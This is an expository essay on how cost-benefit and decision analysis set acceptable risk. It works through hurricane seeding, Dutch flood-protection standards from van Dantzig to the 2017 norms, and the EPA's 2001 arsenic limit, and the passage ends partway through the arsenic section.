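# Cost-Benefit and Decision Analysis as a Way to Decide Acceptable Risk

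## Acceptable risk as a choice among options

In engineering, economics and public policy, an acceptable risk is a danger that a person, firm or government is willing to tolerate for the sake of something else. Regulators face this choice whenever they license a reactor, approve a drug or limit a pollutant in drinking water, because they cannot eliminate these dangers and each further reduction requires giving something up. Two formal methods for making such choices emerged in the mid-twentieth century. Cost-benefit analysis, which American engineers first used on a large scale for dams and river works, compares options by the money value of their expected gains minus their expected losses. Decision analysis, which the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard named in 1966, compares options by expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability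 and adding the results.

By the 1970s, the dispute over nuclear power had popularized the question "How safe is safe enough?" The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission funded a review of possible answers by three psychologists, Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, with Ralph Keeney and Stephen Derby. It was published as a book, *Acceptable Risk*, in 1981. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) held that the question has no answer as people ask it. People accept an option, and the risk comes with it. A patient who agrees to an operation with a 2 percent chance of death does so because she thinks the operation is better than the illness. Her consent doesn't mean she finds a 2 percent chance of dying tolerable in itself, and she would refuse the same risk for an operation to straighten her nose.

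Suppose a city owns an old gas main with a one in 1,000 chance of a serious explosion each year. Relining the pipe would cost $5 million and cut the chance to one in 10,000. If relining is the city's best option, one in 10,000 is the acceptable risk. Now suppose a contractor offers a new plastic pipe, also for $5 million, with a chance of one in 50,000. The risk from relining hasn't changed, but it is no longer acceptable because the city can get a safer pipe for the same price. If the city has only $5 million and learns that spending it on road junctions would save more lives, the old main's risk of one in 1,000 may become acceptable for now.

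Instead of comparing options, a regulator can set a fixed ceiling on risk, such as one death a year per million people exposed, and judge each activity against it separately. Such a ceiling is easy to apply and check, but it allows a risk below the ceiling even when removing it would cost very little, and forbids a risk above it even when the activity has an enormous benefit.

On the options view, an acceptable option may be only the least bad of several bad ones, and people who live beside the gas main may reasonably go on resenting it. The view also gives considerable power to whoever lists the options. A pipe company can make relining acceptable by leaving plastic pipe off the list, and no calculation on the remaining options will reveal the omission.

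### From a list of options to a number

Formal analysis goes through four stages. Analysts begin by defining the problem, which means listing the options (doing nothing is one of them) and the consequences that matter. They then work out how each option leads to each consequence, and with what probability. After that they put the consequences on a common scale, so that a death, a burned house and a month of roadworks can stand in one sum. Finally they combine the probabilities and the values into a single figure for each option:

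value of an option = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where each p is the probability of an outcome under that option and each v is how good or bad the outcome would be. The option with the highest figure is the best one, and whatever risk it carries is the acceptable risk.

The hard part of applying the formula is estimating its inputs. Analysts in the 1970s knew that a reactor core meltdown was possible but unlikely. To learn how unlikely, they needed many more years of operating experience, and even that would help only if the reactors, their crews and the threats to them stayed much the same. They had to estimate the effects of low doses of radiation or toxic chemicals by extrapolating from animals or from people who had received high doses. People fill such gaps with judgment, and psychologists have found that they make systematic errors when judging unfamiliar, improbable events. They neglect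 how common something is in general, and they trust small samples too much. There is little evidence that experts avoid these errors once they have to go beyond their data.

Cost-benefit analysis and decision analysis share the four stages and differ mostly in the common scale they use. Cost-benefit analysts use money, and they take prices from markets where they can. For deaths they use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. The VSL is meant for small risks spread over many people, not for setting the price of rescuing a particular trapped miner. Much of the evidence comes from the extra wages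 in dangerous jobs, which is reliable to the extent that workers know the dangers and have other jobs to go to.

Once analysts measure effects in money, they must still define what it means for society to gain when some people gain and others lose. Cost-benefit analysts use a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks put forward in 1939. It counts a change as an improvement if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. A project that brings a million households $10 each and costs a hundred households $80,000 each passes by $2 million, even if the hundred households receive no compensation. Some analysts therefore apply distributional weights, multipliers that count a dollar for more or less depending on the income of the person who gains or loses it.

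Decision analysts ask decision-makers how they value the possible outcomes. Typically, the analyst offers a city's treasurer a choice between a 1 percent chance of losing $250 million and a certain loss, and varies the certain loss until she has no preference. The expected loss in the gamble is $2.5 million. If she would pay $6 million to avoid the gamble, then a very large loss is disproportionately bad for her city, perhaps because it would bankrupt it, and the analyst draws a utility curve that falls more steeply as losses grow. A cost-benefit analyst who only added up expected dollars would miss this. The treasurer can also include things that have no market price, such as fairness between neighborhoods, if she can say how much of one thing she would give up for another.

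People often can't state their preferences about risk, or can't state them consistently. Their preferences change when the same safety program is described in terms of lives saved rather than lives lost, and many who would rather gamble than accept a sure loss will accept it when it is called an insurance premium. For large new technologies, they may have no settled preference until they form one in response to the question. Decision analysts can interview people about the exact danger under consideration, but the results depend partly on how the interviewer words the questions. Cost-benefit analysts use market data such as wages, which reflect real choices but only those of particular people about particular dangers.

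### Time, ignorance and disagreement

In the gas main example, suppose that an explosion would kill 20 people on average and destroy property worth $50 million. At $10 million per statistical life, the total loss is $250 million. If the chance of an explosion is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected loss is $250,000 a year. Relining the main removes nine-tenths of that, or $225,000 a year, for as long as the lining lasts, assumed here to be 50 years.

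Whether this justifies spending $5 million today depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts reduce future gains and losses to present value. At a rate r, a gain of B dollars in t years has a present value of B / (1 + r)^t. At 3 percent, fifty years of savings are worth about $5.8 million now, so the city should reline the pipe. At 7 percent they are worth about $3.1 million, so it should leave the pipe alone. Changing only the discount rate has changed the acceptable risk by a factor of ten. The effect is much larger over longer periods. A loss of $1 million a century from now has a present value of about $52,000 at 3 percent and a little over $1,000 at 7 percent. People defend discounting by arguing that money invested today grows and that later generations will probably be richer. Economists and philosophers have never agreed on whether either reason applies to deaths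 as well as money.

Sensitivity analysis means repeating a calculation with different inputs, such as the two rates here, to see whether the preferred option changes. One useful form is to solve for the break-even probability, the chance of harm at which two options are equally good. At 3 percent, the city should reline if the old main's yearly chance of exploding is above roughly one in 1,160. The engineers' estimate of one in 1,000 is so close to this threshold that a small error could change the decision. If the break-even probability were one in a million, the city could decide to reline without a precise estimate.

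Sensitivity analysis reveals little about errors that all lean the same way, because analysts usually vary one input at a time, over a range that seems sensible to them. The U.S. Reactor Safety Study of 1975 asked experts for a high and a low figure for the failure rates of components, with only a 5 percent chance that the true rate was above the high figure and a 5 percent chance that it was below the low one. Experiments with other people and other tasks had found that asking this way regularly produces ranges that are too narrow. If the same thing happened with the reactor experts, most of the study's ranges were too narrow, and varying the inputs within those ranges could not have revealed the problem.

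Sometimes the best option is to find out more before choosing. The value of information is how much the expected outcome improves if the decision-maker learns something first, and it is zero if nothing learned could change the decision. Suppose the engineers' one in 1,000 is an average over two equally likely cases. Either the main is sound, with a chance of one in 10,000, or it is corroded, with a chance of 19 in 10,000. Relining a corroded main is worth about $6 million net, at 3 percent, while relining a sound one wastes about $4.4 million. The city currently plans to reline either way. A reliable inspection would spare it that waste half the time, so the inspection is worth up to $2.2 million.

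All of this assumes that the engineers can agree on a probability, or at least a range. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or the values to use, so each may calculate a different expected value. Methods for this situation look for options that turn out tolerably under many different assumptions. Researchers developed them largely while working on problems such as climate policy.

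### The decision to seed hurricanes

Howard, with James Matheson and Warner North, applied decision analysis to a public danger in *The Decision to Seed Hurricanes* (*Science*, 1972). The analysis is small enough to redo on one sheet of paper.

Seeding was meant to weaken a hurricane by dropping silver iodide into the clouds just outside its eyewall, the ring of storm around the calm center. The silver iodide would freeze water droplets, which would release heat and make the clouds grow until they replaced the old eyewall with a wider one. Air circling farther from the center moves more slowly. NOAA, the U.S. weather and ocean agency, reports that the experimental program, Project Stormfury, ran from 1962 to 1983 and that even a 10 percent cut in the strongest winds would have been worthwhile. The most encouraging trial came in August 1969, when aircraft seeded Hurricane Debbie on two days.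 U.S. Naval Weather Service Command and NOAA (1970) reported that wind speeds dropped by 31 and 15 percent, but there was no proof that the seeding had caused the drops.

Good results on two days with one storm are not much evidence that seeding works. The usual scientific remedy would have been many more trials, with a random half of the storms left unseeded. Tribus, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for science and technology, objected in *Physical View of Cloud Seeding* (April 1970) to designing experiments that way regardless of expense. He recommended decision analysis because it considers costs as well as statistics. Hurricanes were then causing several hundred million dollars of damage in an average year.

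Howard, Matheson and North considered a hurricane about twelve hours from the coast that the government could either seed or leave alone. If the peak wind did not change before landfall, the storm would do $100 million of damage. From past storms, they estimated that damage rises with roughly the 4.4th power of wind speed, so a 16 percent stronger wind nearly doubles the damage.

They considered three hypotheses: that seeding weakens the peak wind (by 15 percent on average), that it makes no difference, or that it strengthens the wind (by 10 percent on average). After talking with hurricane meteorologists and taking Debbie into account, they put the probabilities at 49, 49 and 2 percent. Before Debbie, the same reasoning would have given about a three in four chance that seeding had no effect. They also had to allow for hurricanes changing on their own. An unseeded storm had about a one in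 four chance of strengthening by 10 percent or more over those twelve hours. Combining the two uncertainties gave the probabilities below, where each row covers a range of outcomes.

| Change in peak wind | Property damage ($ million) | Probability if seeded | Probability if not seeded | Added responsibility cost if seeded ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +32% | 335.8 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 167.9 |
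| +16% | 191.1 | 0.143 | 0.206 | 57.3 |
| none | 100.0 | 0.392 | 0.480 | 5.0 |
| −16% | 46.7 | 0.255 | 0.206 | 0 |
| −34% | 16.3 | 0.172 | 0.054 | 0 |

The expected damage is $116 million without seeding and about $94 million with it, including some $250,000 for the flights. A seeded storm is also less likely to exceed any given level of damage. An official who cared only about property damage would therefore choose to seed, whether cautious or reckless, so the choice doesn't depend on the shape of the utility curve.

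Officials also care about being held responsible for the storm. According to the table, a seeded hurricane still has an 18 percent chance of growing appreciably stronger before it comes ashore. Most of that chance reflects the ordinary behavior of hurricanes, but people in the storm's path would know that government aircraft had just seeded it, and the government could not prove that seeding was not to blame. Howard, Matheson and North measured this responsibility by the extra property damage the government would accept to avoid it: 50 percent more if a seeded hurricane strengthened sharply, 30 percent if it strengthened moderately, and 5 percent if it held steady. These responsibility costs add about $16.5 million to the expected loss from seeding, bringing it to about $111 million. Seeding still has the lower expected loss, but its advantage shrinks from $22 million to $5 million.

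It is debatable whether the responsibility cost belongs in the sum. One reason to include it is that lawsuits do real harm, as does a loss of trust in hurricane warnings among people on the coast. Many people also think that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one, and a decision analyst has no business overruling them. The argument against including it is that a government that counts its own embarrassment is accepting storm damage to other people's homes to spare its officials blame. The result is quite sensitive to this cost, and if it were about a third higher, not seeding would be the better option. With the chance of a harmful effect held at 2 percent and only property damage counted, seeding is worthwhile if it has even a 3 percent chance of working. With responsibility costs included, that chance has to be about 41 percent, not far below the meteorologists' estimate of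 49 percent.

This also makes further experiments valuable. Learning for certain which of the three hypotheses was true before deciding whether to seed a single hurricane would be worth about $13.6 million, mostly from avoiding blame for seedings that have no effect. One more trial seeding would give far weaker evidence, but its expected value is still a little under $3 million for the next decision alone, and the result would also inform later decisions. Experimenters could do the trial far out at sea, where a storm that strengthened would harm no one.

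Howard, Matheson and North concluded that the government should permit seeding in an emergency and continue experiments. They insisted that leaving a storm alone was also a decision, and that someone would be equally responsible for it. Almost forty years later, Klima (2011) cited their warning that seeding would place a "great responsibility" on policy makers, and asked how certain one would have to be about the side effects, and about who would suffer them, before modifying a tropical storm. *Science* published letters from Bernard Power and the geographer Robert Kates, with a reply by Howard, Matheson and North, under the heading *Seeding Hurricanes* (February 1973). William Fairley and Frederick Mosteller reprinted the original article and the correspondence in *Statistics and Public Policy* (1977).

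The government never seeded a hurricane to protect a coast, and seeding probably doesn't work. According to NOAA, Stormfury crews seeded four hurricanes on eight days, and on four of those days the winds dropped by 10 to 30 percent. Meteorologists later observed that hurricanes contain too little of the supercooled water that silver iodide is meant to freeze, and that unseeded storms go through much the same changes as seeded ones. Even at the time, the results were hard to interpret because a hurricane's clouds and structure are always changing. Resources' *hurricane modification* relates that the project's director could report changes in both after crews seeded Hurricane Ginger 70 to 100 miles from its center in September 1971.

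A sound decision can still turn out badly, and finding that seeding has no effect hardly refutes an analysis that gave that possibility a 49 percent probability. In retrospect, though, the analysis looks weak in its estimate of how rarely an unseeded hurricane loses a third of its wind by itself, which determined how much Debbie counted as evidence. In a model where natural changes follow a bell curve with a spread of about 16 percent, such a loss has a two-in-a-hundred chance. If it is really much more common, Debbie was much weaker evidence, and the probability that seeding works should have stayed closer to its earlier value. That could well have reversed the recommendation, because the break-even probability was 41 percent. An analyst who doubted the assumed spread could have tested this by varying it.

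### Rule or aid

Fischhoff and colleagues compared formal analysis with two other approaches, professional judgment and what they called bootstrapping. In professional judgment, engineers or doctors decide by the standards of their trade. Bootstrapping uses the risks that a society has tolerated in the past, or those that occur in nature, as a guide to what it should tolerate now. They judged the three approaches by seven criteria and found that none did well on all of them. The criteria were whether an approach is comprehensive, logically sound, practical, open to evaluation, politically acceptable, compatible with existing institutions, and conducive to learning.

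The hurricane study also scores unevenly. Its great strength is its openness to evaluation, since anyone who dislikes the 30 percent figure for responsibility can substitute another and see how the result changes. It was also conducive to learning, because it estimated how much the next experiment would be worth. It was less comprehensive, because it put nearly everything legal and political about seeding into one column of the table. It would also have been hard to defend politically, because an official who ordered seeding would have had to explain to people with flooded houses that it lowered the expected loss by $5 million.

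How much such faults matter depends on how the analysis is used. A government that treats it as a rule takes the option with the best figure, so the calculation needs to include everything important. Officials who treat it as an aid use it to see what their choice depends on, then decide with other considerations in mind. Read as a rule, the hurricane study amounts to an instruction to seed, while as an aid it comes closer to advice to settle how much blame should count and to find out quickly whether seeding works. Using the analysis as an aid is more modest and, for most public decisions, more defensible. But officials who are free to depart from the result can also use the analysis to justify a choice they had already made, and outsiders will find it difficult to tell whether they have.

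Fischhoff returned to the subject in a 2015 *Science* paper, *The Realities of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*. By then he was writing about technologies such as synthetic biology and geoengineering, whose effects people have to infer long before they experience them. He describes every version of the method as breaking a complicated system into parts and calculating how they would behave together. Analysts use scientific judgment to decide when to stop adding parts and ethical judgment to decide which outcomes to predict. An analyst who counts deaths treats an 80-year-old and an 8-year-old alike, while one who counts lost years of life gives the child far more weight. The two may rank the same pair of options in opposite orders even if they agree on every probability.

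## How the Netherlands calculated an acceptable flood probability

On February 1, 1953, a North Sea storm broke dikes in 67 places in the southwestern Netherlands. The flood killed more than 1,800 people, covered over 150,000 hectares and destroyed about 9,000 buildings. The economic loss was 1.5 to 2 billion guilders, about a tenth of the country's yearly output. The government appointed a committee of hydraulic engineers, the Delta Committee, to prevent another such disaster. That October, the director of the Hydraulic Laboratory at Delft, which advised the committee, asked the mathematician David van Dantzig and his colleagues in Amsterdam how high the dikes should be, given what dikes cost, what a flood would destroy and how often the sea reaches each level.

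The question suited formal analysis unusually well. The options differed only in dike height, engineers could price each one, and most of what a flood would destroy had a known value. There was also a long record of high tides. Dutch engineers had traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood yet observed. In 1939, one of them, Wemelsfelder, plotted fifty years of high tides at Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, and found that tides became exponentially rarer with height, with no sign of a maximum. Van Dantzig (1956) studied the most dangerous type of storm separately and estimated in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* that a tide 75 centimeters higher was ten times rarer. The sea could therefore overtop any dike, and someone had to decide how small a chance of this to accept.

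### The cheapest height

Let h be the water level at which the dike fails. Van Dantzig assumed that any higher water destroys everything behind the dike, a loss of S, and that lower water does no damage. The yearly probability of a flood is then

P(h) = exp(−(h − A)/B)

where A and B come from the tide records. B is the extra height that divides the probability by e, or about 2.7.

The expected loss each year is P(h)S. Its present value, over an unlimited future, is P(h)S/r. Here r is a net discount rate, the interest rate minus the rate at which wealth behind the dike grows. Raising the dike from its present height h₀ costs a fixed sum I₀ plus I′ for each meter, so the total cost is

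C(h) = I₀ + I′(h − h₀) + P(h)S/r

A higher dike costs more to build but leaves a smaller expected loss. At the cheapest height, the cost of the last centimeter equals the loss it prevents. Since P(h) falls at a rate of P(h)/B per meter, this happens when

I′ = P(h)S/(Br), which gives P* = I′Br/S

TU Delft's *Optimization Example* lists the values that the Delta Committee used for South Holland. The potential loss was 24.2 billion guilders, each meter of dike cost 40.1 million, B was 0.33 meters, A was 1.96 meters and r was 1.5 percent. So

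P* = 40.1 million × 0.33 × 0.015 / 24.2 billion ≈ 0.0000082

or about one flood in 122,000 years, which TU Delft rounds to 125,000. The dike that provides this protection is 5.83 meters high. The expected loss that remains is a little under 200,000 guilders a year, exactly the yearly interest, at the net rate, on the cost of raising the dike by another 33 centimeters.

If the flood loss S doubles, the best flood probability P* halves, to about one in 244,000. The dike needs to be only 23 centimeters higher (B times the logarithm of 2), which adds about 9 million guilders to a project of more than 200 million. The expected yearly loss doesn't change, because the flood is twice as damaging and half as likely. Doubling the discount rate lowers the best dike height by 23 centimeters. Because these changes affect the height so little, van Dantzig could get a useful answer from rough estimates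 of loss and cost. He had more reason to worry about the tide curve, which he was extending from 65 years of reliable data to an event expected once in more than 100,000 years. He acknowledged that nothing guaranteed the curve would hold that far.

### Deaths and doubtful constants

Van Dantzig was reluctant to put a price on human life. He considered using what the state already spent on saving lives, for example by abolishing unguarded railway crossings, but the state spent a great deal on dangers that had caught the public's imagination and refused small sums for others. He then tried doubling the material loss to allow for deaths. For the 1953 flood, he wrote, this came to about 100,000 guilders per life, far more than anyone would accept as a general norm. (Dividing his own figures gives something closer to a million.) But any sum he thought acceptable would barely have changed the height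 of the dikes. With the South Holland numbers, adding 5 percent to the loss S raises the best dike height by less than 2 centimeters.

He concluded that the authorities, rather than scientists, should choose a multiplier for S to account for deaths and for the disorder and shock that a flood causes. He used a factor of two in his own calculation. This leaves the decision with people who are accountable for it, but because the multiplier applies to property, it gives more weight to a death in a district with expensive buildings than to a death in a farming area.

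Several other inputs were also guesses. Van Dantzig estimated that the dikes were sinking about 70 centimeters a century relative to the sea, but called the figure very uncertain. To allow for such uncertainty, he took the least favorable realistic value for each input, which gave a height of 6.73 meters at Hook of Holland. He thought it too pessimistic to assume the worst about everything at once, and settled on roughly 6 meters. He also questioned why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on the interest rate at one arbitrary moment.

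In 1958 the Netherlands adopted a less demanding standard. Central Holland's dikes had to withstand any water level with a yearly chance of more than one in 10,000, which meant 5 meters at Hook of Holland. According to *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2006), van Dantzig's calculation was one argument for this standard but not the most important one, and he expressed great disappointment with the standard in his final report of 1960. His disappointment was reasonable on the South Holland numbers, in which the lower dike saves about 33 million guilders in construction but adds about 148 million to the present value of expected flood losses.

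The committee chose the lower height because it guessed that dikes had strength to spare, making the real chance of a flood 12.5 times smaller than the chance of exceeding the design water level. On this guess, a design level exceeded once in 10,000 years meant a flood once in 125,000 years, which matched van Dantzig's optimum. The guess was badly wrong. A later national risk analysis found that dikes often fail before water reaches the top, for instance through piping, in which seeping water washes away the sand underneath. TU Delft reports that river dikes designed for a water level expected once in 1,250 years often have a flood probability of around one in 100. Van Dantzig's model couldn't have shown this, since the only failure it included was water coming over the top.

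### Eijgenraam's correction

The formula is also flawed because, as the growth rate of wealth approaches the interest rate, r and P* approach zero and the best dike becomes infinitely high. In an earlier report, also titled *Economic decision problems for flood prevention*, Van Dantzig (1954) had noticed the related problem that no reserve fund could be large enough to cover future losses if the growth of wealth and the sinking of the land together outpaced interest. He called this case anomalous but not unrealistic. Over the next fifty years, the Dutch economy grew by about 3.8 percent a year. With an interest rate of 4 percent, r is then only 0.2 percent.

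Carel Eijgenraam, an economist at the government's forecasting bureau, found the cause while preparing a cost-benefit analysis of river works. Van Dantzig had planned to raise the dikes periodically to make up for sinking, but he expected the first heightening to provide for all future growth in wealth. That is unnecessary, because people who have more to lose in fifty years can raise the dike again then.

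The problem has two parts, when to raise the dike and by how much, and Eijgenraam compares it to restocking a warehouse. Each project has fixed costs, such as planning and moving equipment, so it is better to do a large job occasionally than to add a few millimeters every year. Between jobs, the expected yearly loss climbs as the water rises and the area grows richer. The dike should be raised when the resulting drop in expected yearly loss equals a year's interest on the whole cost of the job. If building costs stay the same, so do the upper and lower limits of the expected loss. The limits of the flood probability must fall, however, because the loss from a flood keeps growing. If that loss doubles between one heightening and the next, the probability just after the work has to be half what it was after the previous heightening.

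Eijgenraam's result keeps much of van Dantzig's formula. In the middle of Eijgenraam's range, the expected yearly loss roughly equals the yearly interest on the cost of raising the dike by B. This calculation uses the full interest rate instead of the net rate, and the average cost per meter, including fixed costs, instead of the marginal cost. Dividing the expected yearly loss by the current value of S gives the middle probability for this year, and officials have to repeat the division as S grows.

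Eijgenraam tested the correction on Central Holland, using van Dantzig's most pessimistic inputs. The first heightening hardly changed, at 236 centimeters instead of 244. The next would come 73 years later and add 129 centimeters, while van Dantzig had planned only 75 centimeters to offset sinking. Replacing the inputs with what happened after 1953 made little difference, partly because two changes happened to offset each other. The economy grew almost twice as fast as van Dantzig had assumed, while the sea at Hook of Holland rose much more slowly than in his pessimistic case.

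On these figures, the flood probability in 1953 should have been no higher than about one in 4,200 before work began and about one in 113,000 when it was finished. The legal standard of one in 10,000 lies inside that range. It was a reasonable signal to start planning a new dike but a poor design target, since a dike that only just meets the standard falls below it as soon as the water rises. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2007) therefore recommended separate standards for testing old dikes and designing new ones. It proposed the middle probability as the test, because that leaves about twenty years to finish the work before the risk becomes too high.

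### The national study

In 2008 a second Delta Committee advised making every legal standard at least ten times stricter, because the population and the economy had grown so much since the 1950s. The committee did not compare costs and benefits, but the government had already ordered a national study that would. In *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues (2014) extended the model to all 53 large dike rings, as the Dutch call areas enclosed by dikes or high ground. Engineers estimated the cost of up to twenty possible height increases for each of 652 stretches of dike, and others simulated more than 600 floods to see how far the water would spread and how deep it would be.

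The study also replaced van Dantzig's multiplier with a survey of what people living behind dikes would pay for a lower risk. This gave a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about €6 million, compared with €2.5 million for road safety. Kind (2014), in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, puts the flood figure at about €7 million. Deaths, injuries and other intangible harm made up around 30 percent of the total damage.

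Three of Kind's areas show why the efficient standards vary so much.

| Dike ring | Flood damage in 2050 (€ billion) | Cost of a tenfold cut in flood probability (€ million) | Damage divided by cost | Efficient yearly flood probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-3, near Rotterdam | 75.1 | 348 | 216 | 1 in 13,700 |
| 43, Betuwe | 70.8 | 850 | 83 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 50, Zutphen | 6.6 | 35 | 189 | 1 in 8,700 |

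Betuwe has almost as much to lose as the area near Rotterdam, but it has a very long dike. Zutphen has less than a tenth as much to lose, but it deserves better protection than Betuwe because protecting it is cheap. Across all the areas, Kind found that the efficient standard, expressed in years between floods, is about 38 times the ratio of damage to cost. Van Dantzig's formula gives a similar multiple, 42, at the study's discount rate of 5.5 percent.

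The study found that most existing standards were strict enough. The exceptions were parts of the Rhine and Meuse, the southern part of Flevoland around the fast-growing city of Almere, and some areas near Rotterdam. Earlier officials had given the coast the strictest standards because its land is lowest. In the simulations, river floods were deeper, up to 4 or 5 meters, and so more destructive.

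Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues put the cost of improving these three regions at €3.7 billion, against €11.5 billion for the committee's tenfold increase everywhere. They claim the €7.8 billion difference as savings, but they are judging their own study, and the committee's advice had not become law. Their better argument is that the work they recommend reduces expected losses in its first year by at least 5.5 percent of its cost, compared with about 1 percent for the rest of the committee's program.

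They also estimate that the improvements would prevent about €10 billion in flood losses between 2017 and 2050, and call this a very high return. But they add up the yearly benefits without discounting them. Discounted at 5.5 percent, the benefits are worth a little over €4 billion, assuming they rise evenly. That is still more than the cost, though by a much smaller margin, and the dikes will go on preventing losses after 2050.

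The individual standards are far less precise than they look. When the analysts varied all the uncertain inputs together, a calculated standard of one in 2,000 had an 80 percent range from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000. The largest source of uncertainty was the damage a flood would do in 2050. Kind also added 8 percent to material damage to account for households' dislike of the risk of ruin, assuming that the government would repay three-quarters of their losses. No law obliges it to repay any fixed share, and if it repaid only half, the addition would be 41 percent. The ranking of the areas was much more stable than the standards, and stable enough to justify rejecting a uniform tenfold increase.

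### A minimum for each person

In 2012 the state secretary for infrastructure and the environment accepted the study's main conclusions but required the new standards to guarantee a minimum level of protection everywhere behind the dikes. For the standards that took effect in 2017, officials therefore set a maximum yearly probability of failure for each stretch of dike by considering the economic optimum, the risk to each individual, and the risk of many deaths in one flood. The policy is that nobody behind the main dikes should have more than a one in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood each year.

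Suppose a thinly populated area with a long dike has an efficient flood probability of one in 450 a year, the figure Eijgenraam calculated for IJsselland in 2006. If a flood would kill one in 100 of the people there, each resident's yearly risk of death is one in 45,000, more than twice the limit of one in 100,000. The flood probability then has to fall to one in 1,000, even though the extra work costs more than the losses it prevents. In a city with a short dike, the economic optimum is usually stricter than the individual limit, so the limit has no effect.

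Eijgenraam had argued that such a minimum cannot come from cost-benefit analysis and is a purely political decision. He also pointed out that the efficient solution is equal in a different sense, because it ranks the areas in roughly the same order as if the government had given every resident the same sum to spend on the local dike. People with long dikes and few neighbors get less safety for that sum. As a cheaper alternative to raising the minimum, he suggested that whoever sets the standards should pay for any flood damage that still occurs. This would work well for houses and cattle, but it can't compensate people who drown.

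Adding up everyone's gains and losses can make a high risk to a few people acceptable because protecting them is expensive. The Dutch government decided that expense could not justify exposing anyone to more than a certain level of risk, so it set a minimum level of protection. To this extent it went back to a fixed ceiling on risk, contrary to the options view. The optimization still determines how much protection to provide above the minimum. It can also show what the minimum costs in each area, which politicians need to know to choose its level sensibly.

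### Keeping the standards up to date

Dutch law fixes the probabilities, although the optimum behind them changes every year. Eijgenraam had proposed revising them about every ten years. A simpler method comes from den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok (2025), in *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences*, who return to van Dantzig's formula and make it depend on the date of the work:

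P*(t) = (I′Br/S₀) × f/(1 + g)^t

Here S₀ is the loss from a flood today, g is the rate of economic growth and t is the number of years until the dike is raised. The factor f allows for waves and for the rising cost of building on a dike that is already high. The approach agreed well with the economic calculations behind the 2017 standards for 73 stretches of dike. If growth is 2 percent and a project planned for this year is delayed by thirty years, the optimal flood probability falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 18,000. Engineers can make that adjustment without running the national model again.

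They would also update a standard when a dike's design changes the damage a flood would cause. A dike with a clay core breaks more slowly than one made of sand and lets less water through, so S is smaller and a somewhat higher probability of failure is efficient. Under a fixed probability, the clay dike must still meet the same standard. Den Heijer and colleagues warn that measures that limit flood damage are easily dropped, or never considered, because they don't help meet the legal standard.

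This kind of updating applies only to the economic part of the standard. A resident's chance of drowning depends on how likely a flood is, how deep the water gets and whether there is time to leave. It doesn't rise when the area becomes richer. As the Dutch economy grows, the economic optimum will become stricter than the individual minimum in more places, and the minimum will set the standard mostly where there is little new to protect.

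## How the US arsenic rule's cost-benefit analysis was checked

Anyone can recalculate Van Dantzig's best dike height from five inputs and a line of algebra. Official analyses today can run to hundreds of pages, and the agencies that write them often have a decision to defend. Other people need to be able to check such an analysis if it is to settle which risk is acceptable.

In January 2001, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Arsenic seeps into groundwater from rock, and at high concentrations it causes cancer of the bladder, lungs and skin. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arsenic in Drinking Water*, the old limit dated from 1975, before arsenic was classified as a carcinogen. The incoming Bush administration suspended the new limit and asked for more study. Economists, lawyers,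 a physicist and three expert panels then reviewed EPA's calculations.

The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to set each limit as close as feasible to a health goal, which for arsenic is zero. Since 1996, the agency may choose a looser limit if the benefits of the strictest feasible one would not justify its costs. It must then choose the most protective limit whose benefits justify its costs. That limit can be much stricter than the one with the largest net benefit, which is the best choice on the options view.

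### EPA's figures

EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2001) compared four arsenic limits, including 3 parts per billion, the strictest feasible limit. The money figures are in millions of 1999 dollars a year.

| Limit (parts per billion) | Deaths prevented per year | Benefits | Costs at 3 percent | Costs at 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33–74 | 214–491 | 698 | 792 |
| 5 | 29–54 | 191–356 | 415 | 472 |
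| 10 | 21–30 | 140–198 | 180 | 206 |
| 20 | 10–11 | 66–75 | 67 | 77 |

The deaths are from bladder and lung cancer, the only two diseases for which EPA thought it had enough evidence to estimate deaths. It based the estimates on data from villages in Taiwan where the water contained far more arsenic than American water does. The villagers also took in arsenic from their food and the water they cooked it in, so attributing all their cancers to the water they drank would overstate the risk of drinking it. Only the low end of each range corrects for this. EPA declined to choose a best estimate in between.

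The analysis valued each death prevented at a VSL of $6.1 million and each nonfatal cancer prevented at $607,000. The second figure is what people would pay to avoid chronic bronchitis, used because nobody had measured what they would pay to avoid a nonfatal cancer. At a limit of 10 µg/L, the low estimate is 21.3 deaths and 16.1 nonfatal cancers prevented, and multiplying these by their values gives the published benefit of $140 million.

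EPA's own table only weakly supports its conclusion that a limit of 10 "best" justified its costs. At a 3 percent discount rate, lowering the limit from 20 to 10 adds $73 million to $122 million in benefits and $114 million in costs, so the benefits exceed the costs only near the top of the range. At 7 percent, the added cost is $129 million, more than even the highest benefit estimate. Counting only the benefits given a dollar value, a limit of 20 is the better choice in most of these cases, and at 7 percent keeping the old limit of 50 is better still.

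The agency therefore relied on benefits it had not priced, which the act explicitly allows. It listed ten of them, including skin, liver and prostate cancer, heart disease and damage to the nervous system, but never stated how large they would have to be to justify the stricter limit. On its figures, the unpriced benefits of lowering the limit from 20 to 10 had to be worth up to $40 million a year at a 3 percent discount rate, or $56 million at 7 percent. That is equivalent to preventing seven to nine more deaths a year, which does not seem impossible for ten kinds of illness. Readers could have judged the agency's claim much more easily if it had given that number.

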